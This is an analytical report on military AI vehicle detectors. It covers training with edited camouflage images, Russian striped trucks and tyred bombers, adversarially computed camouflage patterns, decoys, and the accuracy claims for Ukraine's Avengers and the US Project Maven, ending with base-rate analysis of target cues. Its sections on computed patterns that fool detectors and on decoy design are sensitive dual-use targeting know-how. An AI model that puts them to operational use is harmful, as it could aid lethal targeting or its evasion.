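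The best results generally came from a mix of one quarter edited images and three quarters real ones, with each real photograph repeated about nine times to supply enough real images. As a comparison, the team laid plain black bars over the photographs, hiding between 20 and 40 per cent of each image. This trained the detector on partly hidden vehicles but not on anything that looked like camouflage.

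| Added to the real photographs | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen edits, half the mix | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

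Training on Qwen's edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, without hurting performance on uncovered vehicles. Training on the black bars recovered 5.8, so a little under half of the improvement may come from practice with hidden parts, and the rest from the realistic look of the branches and nets. Using both together gave 69.9 again.

The quality of the edits matters a good deal. Flux often failed to follow parts of its instructions, and overall its images helped no more than the bars did. A detector trained on Flux's images alone scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncovered ones. Stein and colleagues think it had learned to rely on traces of the editing that real photographs lack. If so, the developers had introduced this shortcut themselves. About a tenth of the edited images had visible faults, such as a missing or enlarged barrel, but removing those images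 made no meaningful difference.

The unmodified Qwen model lowered the score for multispectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9, probably because it had seen few pictures of this specialised equipment. The team fine-tuned it on 14 pairs of images, each with a real photograph of a covered vehicle and a version from which Qwen had removed the cover. Edits from the fine-tuned model raised the multispectral score to 76.5, and to 79.8 when they made up half the training mix. With that larger share, however, the score for foliage was 11.3 points lower than with the unmodified model. An army might accept the lower foliage score if it knew its enemy used multispectral covers.

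The multispectral figures are the least reliable in the study. The scores behind the 70.9 had a standard deviation of 4.6 over three runs, so the apparent harm could be due to chance. The 79.8 was steadier, with a standard deviation of 1.4, but it is the best of many configurations tried on the same 69 photographs. The team also appears to have chosen the one-quarter mix by its scores on the test images, which would inflate the results a little. However, they chose checkpoints by performance on uncamouflaged vehicles, which may have lowered the results by discarding some that coped better with camouflage.

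### From close-up photographs to drone footage

Most of the TNO photographs show vehicles from close by and at ground level, and the vehicles are generally easy to see under their covers. The detector struggled mainly to tell one type from another, so the drop of 29.8 points comes mostly from classification errors. Marking a PzH 2000 as a Leopard 2 tank, for example, would count as an error, although an operator would still see a box around an armoured vehicle.

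A drone crew, by contrast, must first notice the howitzer, which may be only a few dozen pixels wide. Camouflage could reduce accuracy more in this case because a net can hide the whole object, or less if the crew only needs a box marked "vehicle". Wang and colleagues' detectors searched for tiny targets from the air, but they had trained on camouflaged ones, so their scores don't measure how much an unfamiliar cover would reduce accuracy.

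The TNO comparison also used different photographs for covered and uncovered vehicles. Camouflaged vehicles tend to stand in woods and fields, so some of the drop may come from the surroundings, as it did in Shaya's radar tests. Stein and colleagues deliberately used very few photographs, 24 per type, and tested only one detector. A force with thousands of varied photographs might see a smaller drop.

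### Why pictures of camouflaged animals are a poor substitute

Researchers have much larger collections of camouflaged objects, but many consist of animal pictures. COD10K, one of the standard sets, contains 5,066 camouflage images, all of animals, according to *The Making and Breaking of Camouflage* (2023). *CAMotion* (2026) reports that the 76 images in another set, CHAMELEON, came from a Google search for "camouflaged animal". There are also military sets, including one with 3,000 images listed in *A Survey of Camouflaged Object Detection and Beyond* (2024).

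Models trained on these collections mostly learn to trace an object's outline, pixel by pixel. *Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection* (2025) argues that this is inefficient for tasks that only need an object's location, such as military strikes. Tracing also doesn't teach a model to identify the object, so a model that perfectly traces a moth on bark has had no practice in telling a howitzer from a tank.

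Most of these models are also trained and tested only on images that contain a camouflaged object. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?*, tested three of them on 1,000 pictures of empty scenery. Two marked a camouflaged object in about 95 per cent of the pictures. The third, designed for less controlled scenes, did so in 20.2 per cent. This weakness did not show in the models' high scores on the usual benchmarks, and it would be serious in drone footage, where most frames are empty.

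The collections also cover little variety, even among animals. Luo, Lin and Lin (2025), in *Synthetic-to-Real Camouflaged Object Detection*, note that labelling one COD10K image takes about an hour, which keeps the sets small and limits them to few species. They tried artificial images instead, made by a generator that blends objects into backgrounds. The results are sometimes absurd, such as a rabbit against the sky. One model trained only on these images scored 0.400 on a weighted version of the F-measure when tested on real images from COD10K. It sometimes mistook the texture of branches for a hidden animal.

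The same model reached 0.520 when Luo and colleagues added real images without labels. In their method, one copy of the model proposes outlines for the real images, and the program keeps those that look reliable for the next round of training. This could suit armies, which have large amounts of unlabelled drone video. But the added images came from the same collection as the test images, and the study did not test the method on military vehicles. None of these studies trained a model on animals and then tested it on vehicles, so the case against the animal collections rests on how much the two tasks differ, and there is no measured loss to compare with the TNO figures.

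## How do armies deceive the detectors?

Armies can hide parts of a vehicle with nets and branches. They can also leave it in plain view and change its appearance, for example by repainting it, so that the camera records it clearly but the detector gives it a low score or the wrong label. Both methods are meant to make the detector miss a real vehicle. Armies can also build dummies so that the detector reports vehicles that aren't there.

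### The striped trucks of 2026

At the end of May 2026, Russian military bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted with black and white stripes. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns, one of broad, fairly straight bands and one of leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tyres. According to RFE/RL, Ukraine had been stepping up its drone attacks on Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the US-made Hornet. This attack drone has software that can flag vehicles for its operator. Russian bloggers and Western analysts thought the paint was meant to counter such software.

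Russia's zebra stripes resemble dazzle camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Its clashing shapes led submarine commanders to misjudge a ship's speed and heading. The Ukrainian site Defense Express, quoted in UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, argues that the Russians misunderstood the idea, because machine vision works nothing like a naval rangefinder. That is a fair point about the history, but the stripes could still confuse software for a different reason.

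Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", a domain shift like those that nets and branches cause. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, expects stripes to affect any detector not trained on them, though he did not estimate by how much. Even a partial effect would hide a truck from the detector if it lowered the truck's score below the threshold.

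Humphreys said that "a human can easily detect the disguise", and The War Zone points out that a striped truck is far more conspicuous than a green one. A person who has never seen a striped truck still recognises its cab and wheels and sees that it is driving along a road. Detectors often depend on narrower features. *The Economist*, in an article that Infobae published in Spanish, gives the example of a plastic turtle, made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017, whose shell pattern led a computer to classify it as a rifle.

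It isn't clear which stage of an attack the paint is meant to disrupt. The War Zone assumes it is the search, when software scans for possible targets. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint from France 24, wrote about the Hornet's final approach instead. The paint would probably help less at that stage, because once an operator has selected a truck, the software only has to keep following it, which it can do without recognising it as a truck.

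### Heat and retraining

The stripes may make no difference to a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat, because the engine stays just as warm. In strong sun the black bands may get hotter than the white ones and show up faintly, but that would not hide the engine. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious, saying the outcome depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature or the crew adds thermal camouflage.

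Ukraine can also retrain its detectors. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and force Ukraine to start again. The swirls that appeared soon after the first stripes may be an early example of such a change. But retraining may be quicker than he suggests, because developers could use software to add stripes to existing photographs, as Stein and colleagues did with nets and branches. They could even train a drone to look for the stripes, which The War Zone notes are unlike anything else on the battlefield.

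Retraining also risks making a detector mistake civilian vehicles for military ones, and both use the roads that these drones patrol. Marijan warned that a detector trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. De Cubber said of military detectors in general that one trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Developers therefore want a detector that recognises an army truck under any paint but doesn't mistake a removal lorry for one, and improving one of these abilities can weaken the other.

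Painting on a pattern may be worthwhile even if it works only briefly. Marijan described the tactic as part of a war of attrition, in which each side makes the other spend effort adapting.

### Does the paint work?

Nobody appears to have published a field measurement of the stripes' effect, and most of the available opinions come from people with a stake in the answer. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that the stripes will not prevent strikes at all, but he gives no figures. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, told *The Economist* that the Russians were adapting but Ukraine was adapting faster. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint has less reason than Kolesnyk or Brave1 to play it down,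 and he also thought it unlikely to affect modern algorithms.

The closest thing to data is a count by Tochnyi, a group that monitors public footage. It located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report from *The Telegraph*. The count cannot be used to test whether the striped paint works, because it does not separate striped trucks from plain ones and the first photographs of stripes date from the last days of that month.

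Later footage of burning striped trucks would not show whether the stripes fool the software either. It would show that drones can hit such trucks, but any truck the software overlooked would be missing from the strike videos. For a proper comparison, people would have to go through the drones' full recordings and count how many striped and plain trucks drove past and how many of each the software marked. Ukraine presumably has such recordings but has little reason to publish the result of such a count.

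### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 showed a Russian Tu-95MS bomber parked at Engels air base with rows of old tyres on its wings and body. The War Zone suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up tyres in a discussion of AI and data. She called them a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treats this as confirmation of its theory. Moore did confirm that the trick can work on software, but her published remarks include no error rate and no evidence that tyres ever saved a bomber from a Ukrainian weapon. Like the stripes, the tyres would not fool a person.

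### Patterns computed against a detector

The stripes and tyres are improvised, but researchers can also use software to calculate a surface pattern that lowers a particular detector's scores. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such patterns on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet. The study used 728 aerial images containing cars in New Zealand and 400 everyday photographs of vehicles, including boats and aircraft. Software repainted each vehicle in the images to resemble either the ground next to it or something common in that kind of scene, such as trees, while also lowering the detector's confidence.

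The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Images and detector | Unaltered vehicle | Resembling the ground beside it | Resembling a common object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | 98.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Aerial, ViTDet | 97.8 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Everyday, Faster R-CNN | 85.6 | 15.0 | 16.6 |
| Everyday, ViTDet | 91.4 | 19.2 | 12.5 |

The scores fell by 69 to 87 points. The decrease of "more than 38%" given in the abstract is only the smallest margin over rival methods. Most of the drop came from designing the pattern to fool the detector. When Fang and colleagues repainted the vehicles in the everyday photographs only to match their surroundings, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 85.6 to about 66.

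An army would rarely have a copy of its enemy's detector. Fang and colleagues therefore tried their patterns on detectors other than the one they aimed at, and average precision still fell by at least 47 points each time. In the aerial images, the patterns aimed at ViTDet reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 11.4, lower than the average of 22.9 for patterns aimed at Faster R-CNN itself. The detectors evidently share some weaknesses. Filtering the images first helped the detectors only a little. The better of two standard filters raised Faster R-CNN's score on everyday photographs from 15.0 to 29.8.

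All these figures come from edited pictures, and the software fitted each pattern to one photograph taken from one direction. A real truck's paint stays the same while a drone circles it. The researchers moved some painted vehicles, unchanged, to new backgrounds, where Faster R-CNN scored 38.2 instead of 99.5, but they did not change the viewing angle. They acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model a vehicle's three-dimensional shape or its materials.

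The researchers ran their physical test on small 3D-printed models rather than real vehicles. They projected 15 images onto the models in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone. Faster R-CNN missed the vehicle in all 15, but the researchers counted a vehicle as detected only if it scored above a high threshold, 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. They report that the altered vehicles scored below 0.55 in one group of aerial scenes and below 0.71 in one group of everyday ones, so an operator using a threshold of 0.5 might still have seen some of them marked.

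The evidence on patterns computed to hide people from aerial surveillance has similar gaps. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests patterns printed on a person's clothing. In computer-generated tests, the detector Faster R-CNN missed the person 93 per cent of the time when the pattern was designed to fool it. With the same pattern, seven other detectors missed the person between 40 per cent (YOLOv3) and 96 per cent (Mask R-CNN and FCOS) of the time. A pattern designed to fool YOLOv8 worked less well on other detectors, and YOLOv9 missed the person only 14 per cent of the time. The comparison gives no miss rate for ordinary clothes, so it is unclear how many of these misses would have happened anyway.

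Yan and colleagues tested their pattern on real clothing by filming one person in a printed shirt and trousers from a drone at various angles and distances. They report strong results on five detectors but give them only in a chart. They computed the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the test is weak evidence that it would work against a drone directly overhead. Clothes also fold and move, which makes the problem different from painting a truck.

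Both teams also want their patterns to escape human notice, but neither tested whether people fail to find the target. Fang and colleagues asked volunteers which method's vehicles best matched a reference area or looked most natural. Yan and colleagues measured how closely the colours matched the background.

### Decoys

A decoy is a dummy made to be mistaken for a real vehicle. A detector learns from photographs what a howitzer looks like, so the more closely a dummy copies that appearance, the more confidently the software will mark it. Suppose a front has ten howitzers and ten good dummies. A detector that finds 60 per cent of both produces six correct cues and six false ones. An improved detector that finds 90 per cent of both marks three more howitzers but also three more dummies. If nobody spots the difference, wasted strikes rise from six to nine.

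Every strike on a decoy uses up a munition and the crew's time while a real gun goes on firing. According to RFE/RL, one of the drones that hunt Russian trucks reportedly costs $6,000, so a dummy that costs less to build can pay for itself the first time a drone hits it. Some decoys are cruder, such as the outlines of aircraft and submarines that Russia has painted on its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. It is not known whether they have drawn any.

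Other sensors can expose a dummy because its builder has to copy each property of the real equipment separately. A painted outline of an aircraft produces no aircraft-shaped radar echo and has no height when a drone films it from the side. An inflatable or wooden gun has no warm engine and reflects radar pulses differently from a steel one. Polarization can help distinguish bare metal from plastic.

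None of these checks is conclusive. A dummy builder can add a heater or metal reflectors, and a real howitzer that has stood still all night may be as cold as a dummy. A rule that accepts a target when two cameras agree will not catch a dummy that copies both of the properties they detect. A wreck dragged into a firing position already has the right shape and metal.

A gun's behaviour is harder to fake than its appearance. A real gun fires shells, which radar can detect in flight and trace back to it. The gun's crew also brings up ammunition and leaves tracks. But gathering that evidence may take hours, and a real gun could move in the meantime.

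### Which deceptions can a reviewer catch?

Human review is most useful when people and the detector are fooled by different things. If a retrained detector flags a bakery van because of the stripes on its side, a reviewer who sees the image can quickly reject the cue. The reviewer would recognise a striped army truck just as quickly, but if the stripes hide the truck from the detector, the reviewer never receives a cue for it.

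A good decoy, by contrast, does send a cue to the reviewer, but the picture that comes with it looks like a howitzer to people and software alike. If the reviewer confirms the detection from that picture alone, their agreement adds very little evidence that the gun is real. They would need a thermal image, a radar return or an hour of earlier footage, and enough time to examine it before the decision.

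## What have armies fielded, and how well does it find vehicles?

Researchers built most of the detectors described so far and published how they tested them. The detectors that armies use were trained on far more footage, but only a handful of percentages describing their performance are public. Nearly all of these figures come from the ministries and forces that run the software, or from interviews with people who worked on it. Ukraine's Avengers and the American Project Maven have the fullest public record.

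### Avengers and Delta

Delta is Ukraine's battle-management system, a live map of Ukrainian and Russian positions that soldiers open on a phone, tablet or laptop. Units use it to share intelligence and coordinate drone flights, according to *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, an article the Ministry of Defence wrote for the government website Digital State UA. The detection software, Avengers, marks vehicles in footage from drones and fixed cameras. It runs inside Vezha, the part of Delta that carries live video. If a drone streams a view of our howitzer, Avengers may mark the gun while the drone is still overhead.

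In 2024, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* reported 12,000 detections of vehicles and other equipment a week. It did not say how many of these were real, or whether a tank filmed by three drones was counted three times.

Avengers was trained on an archive of 5 million frames, mostly from Delta's own video, in which people have marked the targets. The archive covers tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that firms could train their models on the archive through a platform called Avengers Labs. Applicants need a licence, must not be under sanctions and must have no owners, managers or business in Russia. Partner countries can join too, and the UK government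 announced British access two weeks later in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026). According to CSIS, military authorities can share such data by selecting the relevant part of the archive and having the firm train its model inside a protected environment.

A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, offers ordinary and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day, especially for drones that intercept aircraft. Fakti.bg, citing Business Insider, reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies use it.

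The ministry does not say how many different vehicles appear in the archive's five million frames, or how many of them were under nets. The frame count can overstate the variety, because a drone that circles a howitzer for one minute at 25 frames a second records 1,500 nearly identical pictures. Still, the archive has far more images than the 360 photographs in the TNO experiment, and it shows the enemy's actual equipment under the enemy's own covers, filmed by the kinds of drone that will have to find it.

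The archive also has a gap that more footage alone will not fill. People can only mark the howitzers they notice, so the detector learns mostly from examples of failed camouflage. If a hidden gun is later discovered when it fires, someone could mark it in the earlier footage, but the ministry does not say whether anyone does this.

### Ukraine's figures for accuracy and speed

Avengers can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, which reports on a 2025 conference in London. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* repeated both figures in October 2026, and the defence publisher Janes repeated the 70 per cent figure. Both outlets credited the ministry, and neither tested the claims.

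The ministry does not say when the 2.2 seconds begin. A detector usually needs only a small fraction of a second per image, so the figure may include a delay in the video link or a wait for matching detections in several frames. Digital State UA writes "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make the figure a best case. The figure does not include the time a person needs to check the result.

The 70 per cent is a recall figure, so calculating it requires knowing how many vehicles were there. The ministry has published no method, but its testers probably compared the software's boxes with boxes drawn by people. If so, a howitzer that both the people and the software overlooked would not count as a miss, and recall on well-hidden vehicles would be lower than 70 per cent. In 2025 the figure referred to vehicles and equipment, but in August 2026 the ministry applied it to "all enemy targets",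 on a page that lists infantry and drones among the targets in the training data. Avengers may have learned to find soldiers as reliably as tanks, or the wording may have become looser.

The ministry does not report Avengers' precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, although this matters more to the operator. Suppose a day's footage contains 1,000 vehicles and Avengers marks 700 of them. Operators would also see about 78 false boxes if nine in ten boxes were correct, but 6,300 if only one in ten were.

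There is no detection rate for camouflaged vehicles. Digital State UA claims that Avengers can detect them "even in fog, snow, or low light", but that would be true even if it found only one in ten. The ministry was more modest in its 2024 announcement, listing tanks camouflaged in forests among the difficult cases its engineers were still training the model on.

### Where the saved time comes from

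In August 2026 the ministry also claimed that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend searching photos and videos for signs of the enemy, according to UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%*. The figure is an upper limit, and the ministry did not name the software or describe a comparison. A year earlier Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, had said that Clarity cut analysts' workload by nearly 90 per cent, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian "Clarity" AI tool detects Russian military equipment in photos and videos* (2025). The ministry's claim may or may not be based on his.

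Clarity searches still photographs from reconnaissance aircraft, which bring back 1,500 to 2,000 images per flight, according to a company representative in *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, 2025). An analyst who spent half a minute on each of 2,000 images would need almost 17 hours. If Clarity flagged 200 of them and the analyst opened only those, the job would take an hour and 40 minutes, or 90 per cent less time.

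But the saving depends on nobody looking at the other 1,800 images. Clarity's maker told the technology site Mezha that a person still writes the final report, to avoid errors or omissions, but someone who opens only the flagged images will catch hardly any omissions. To measure what gets missed, a force would need to have a second analyst search every image from the same flight, and no such comparison seems to be public.

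Ukraine tests some products before buying them. The Ministry of Defence and Brave1 recently tested drones that find and strike moving ground targets by themselves, and six of seven companies passed, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026). The OECD's summary gives neither the pass mark nor an error rate.

### Maven, from drone video to a map of targets

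The American military's Project Maven began with a startup that received $120,000 to train a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared in drone video. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes this history from a book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed hundreds of people about the project.

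That December the team tried its software on video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. The software drew boxes around people, cars and buildings, and a Navy program called Minotaur then placed them on a map, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team revised the algorithm six times in about eight days because the ground differed from the training footage. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the work, gave scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples of differences that caused errors. Early on, the software also labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan, rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book.

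Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir built the display that became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting. Around the same time, the project began training models on satellite photographs.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used the system to find possible targets for the Ukrainians. The corps called them "points of interest", and often passed on an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location for each. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Later upgrades helped the Ukrainians identify mobile missile launchers and the radars that track artillery fire, according to David, who reviewed the book for the Literary Review. Every branch of the US military now has the system, and NATO acquired its own version in 2025.

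Avengers works on one video at a time, whereas Maven Smart System merges many sources on one map. The March 2026 podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) puts the number of data feeds at about 179. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a February 2024 Bloomberg investigation, lists satellite pictures, radar, infrared images, mobile phone locations and social media posts among the system's sources. Vision models mark objects such as tanks and aircraft, and flag when equipment has moved or accumulated. The operator sees potential targets outlined in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike areas in blue. The system also identifies the closest aircraft with suitable weapons.

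A yellow outline is easier to read than a box on shaky video, but a careful operator would need to know what evidence it is based on. If a satellite photographed a tank that morning and someone intercepted its radio nearby, it is a much stronger candidate than a tank-shaped patch in a single picture.

Officials describe the benefit mainly as speed. Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026) reports that Maven compresses the path from detection to strike "from hours to seconds". In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the project, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. Adding language models, which don't find vehicles but speed up the work that follows, raised it to 5,000. That is one target every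 17 seconds around the clock, though many teams would share the work. These are capacity figures, and the official didn't give a figure for how many of the targets would be the right ones.

### How often Maven was right

Manson has since given further accuracy figures in an interview with The Wire China, and the reviews of her book contain others.

| Where and when | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
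| Middle East, December 2017 | About 60% of objects correct, then about 80% after the revisions | Government Executive |
| Somalia, from late 2017 | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |
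| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

The figures in the rows are not on the same scale, and "60 per cent correct" could refer to precision or to something closer to recall. Maven's 60 per cent in both 2017 and 2024 is therefore no evidence that it failed to improve, especially as it had moved from small-drone video to satellite images by then.

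The table contains only one comparison with human analysts. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Even if analysts were more accurate on the same images, the software could search ground that nobody had time to look at, so an army might reasonably use it and have people check what it finds.

Terrain had the clearest effect. Models that had worked against the dusty ground of Afghanistan failed against Philippine jungle. In Ukraine, the models failed in snow and could not recognise Russian tanks. They also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they did not help in judging whether a strike had worked, and they could have identified a wreck as a live target.

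In response, the team redirected satellites, photographed the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and asked its suppliers to retrain their algorithms. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the project kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. The scores "started to come back up", in Manson's words, though she gives no final figure. But a column of tanks on a road is about the easiest vehicle target to see, so better scores on it would be weak evidence that the algorithms could find howitzers in a wood.

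Ten wrong detections per square kilometre add up to 1,000 over a square search area ten kilometres on each side.

The evidence for concealed targets is only anecdotal. According to Kraus, during a raid early in the project, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the people watching had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in under a second. Both stories are about people rather than vehicles, and people remember successes like these better than failures. Still, the stories make it plausible that software sometimes detects what a tired analyst misses.

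Most of these results are also several years old, though some became public only in 2026. The newest remark about accuracy concerns ships. Manson told The Wire China that, despite an enormous collection of images of Chinese vessels, accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be". Maven's models for land vehicles have probably improved since 2022, but nobody outside the program can say by how much.

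### What outsiders have been able to check

No independent measurement of Avengers' accuracy appears to be public. Ukraine has taken Delta to several NATO exercises, but NCIA's *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* describes these as tests of whether Delta can exchange data with NATO systems. Foreign governments are interested in the training archive, which suggests that they think the data is valuable but doesn't show that they have verified the 70 per cent figure.

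Another reason Maven is hard to check is that the Pentagon classifies its budget and has for years exempted its records from freedom-of-information requests. Most of the accuracy figures come from insiders who spoke to Manson, and readers cannot inspect the test procedures behind them. Kraus suggests that the insiders may sometimes have given her a curated view. That makes the unflattering figures somewhat easier to believe, since people promoting the system would have had little reason to invent a detection rate of 10 per cent.

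The British Army has published even less about Asgard, a network that links its sensors and weapons. The army says Asgard will help make it ten times more lethal over the next ten years, but its announcement includes no detection rate.

Laboratory results cannot fill these gaps directly. Wang and colleagues' three-camera system had about the same recall as Avengers, but it was tested on scale models; they also reported its precision. Unlike laboratory systems, fielded software gets fresh footage of the enemy's own vehicles, frequent retraining and several passes over the same ground. But it also has to search far more empty terrain, against an enemy who repaints trucks and moves decoys. The pattern of failure carries over best from the laboratory, since Maven's collapse in new terrain matches what Shaya found with radar images. The TNO test suggests that an unfamiliar net would lower a fielded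 detector's score too, but its loss of 30 points cannot simply be subtracted from Ukraine's 70 per cent.

Testers of the Swedish forest radar could calculate its recall because they had parked the vehicles themselves. Recall can't be calculated this way at the front, where only the Russians know how many howitzers they have hidden in a wood.

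## How likely is it that a flagged object is a real target?

The chance that a box labelled "howitzer" marks a real howitzer depends on the software's recall, how often it flags empty ground, and how rare vehicles are in the area the drone films. Ukraine's figure of 70 per cent measures only recall, the share of real targets the software detects, so it is not the chance that a flagged object is real.

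### Why most cues can be wrong

In an invented example, software searches 10,000 image tiles, which are small squares cut from aerial photographs, and 100 of them contain a vehicle. It flags 70 per cent of the tiles with a vehicle and 2 per cent of the empty ones, producing 70 correct flags and 198 false ones. Only 26 per cent of the flagged tiles contain a vehicle, even though the software classifies 98 per cent of the empty tiles correctly.

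Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of rates. The chance that a flagged tile contains a vehicle is the share of all tiles that contain a vehicle and get a flag, divided by the share of all tiles that get a flag:

P(vehicle | cue) = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

π is the base rate (the share of tiles that contain a vehicle), r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate on empty tiles. In the example, πr is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.0070 and (1 − π)f is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, so the probability that a flagged tile contains a vehicle is 0.0070 ÷ 0.0268, or 0.26. This probability varies greatly with the base rate, even when r and f stay the same.

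| Tiles with a vehicle, out of 10,000 | True cues | False cues | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 180 | 80% |
| 100 | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| 10 | 7 | 200 | 3% |

Precision measured on a test set full of targets is a poor guide to precision on a drone's footage, where targets may be much rarer. Wang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.899 on images that held about one target each, or roughly eight false boxes per 100 images. If only one image in 100 held a target and false boxes appeared at the same rate, 10,000 images would yield about 70 correct boxes and 790 false ones, a precision of 8 per cent. The real figure might be higher, because some of the false boxes in the test may have been real targets with the wrong label, an error that can't occur in images without targets.

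### Sixteen missile sites in 90,000 square kilometres

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) used a real base rate by searching satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China, which contained 16 known sites. An earlier detector from the same group, which averaged 96.4 per cent accuracy in tests, had produced about 2,100 candidate locations. These included all 16 sites, but fewer than one candidate in 100 was real. A newer detector, with an accuracy of 99.4 per cent, cut the list to 354 and still included all 16, so about one candidate in 22 was real.

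The team then had software search each candidate location for the parts of a missile site, such as launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. Combining these detections cut the errors by more than 85 per cent without losing any of the 16 sites. If that reduction applies to the 338 false candidates, about 50 would remain, so roughly one candidate in four would be real.

Missile sites are easier to detect than hidden howitzers because they are hundreds of metres across and often have launch pads arranged in a ring. A single gun under a net has few visible parts.

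### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can greatly raise the share of correct cues or barely change it. The table continues the tile example with two invented reviewers.

| Review | True cues passed | False cues passed | Share right | Real vehicles rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 198 | 26% | 0 |
| Passes 90% of true cues, rejects 90% of false ones | 63 | 20 | 76% | 7 |
| Passes 98% of true cues, rejects 20% of false ones | 69 | 158 | 30% | 1 |

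The second reviewer rejects almost no real vehicles, but more than two thirds of the objects this reviewer approves are not targets. Both sets of rates are assumptions, and a real person's rates may change with the base rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more of the images they were looking for when those images were rarer in their feedback.

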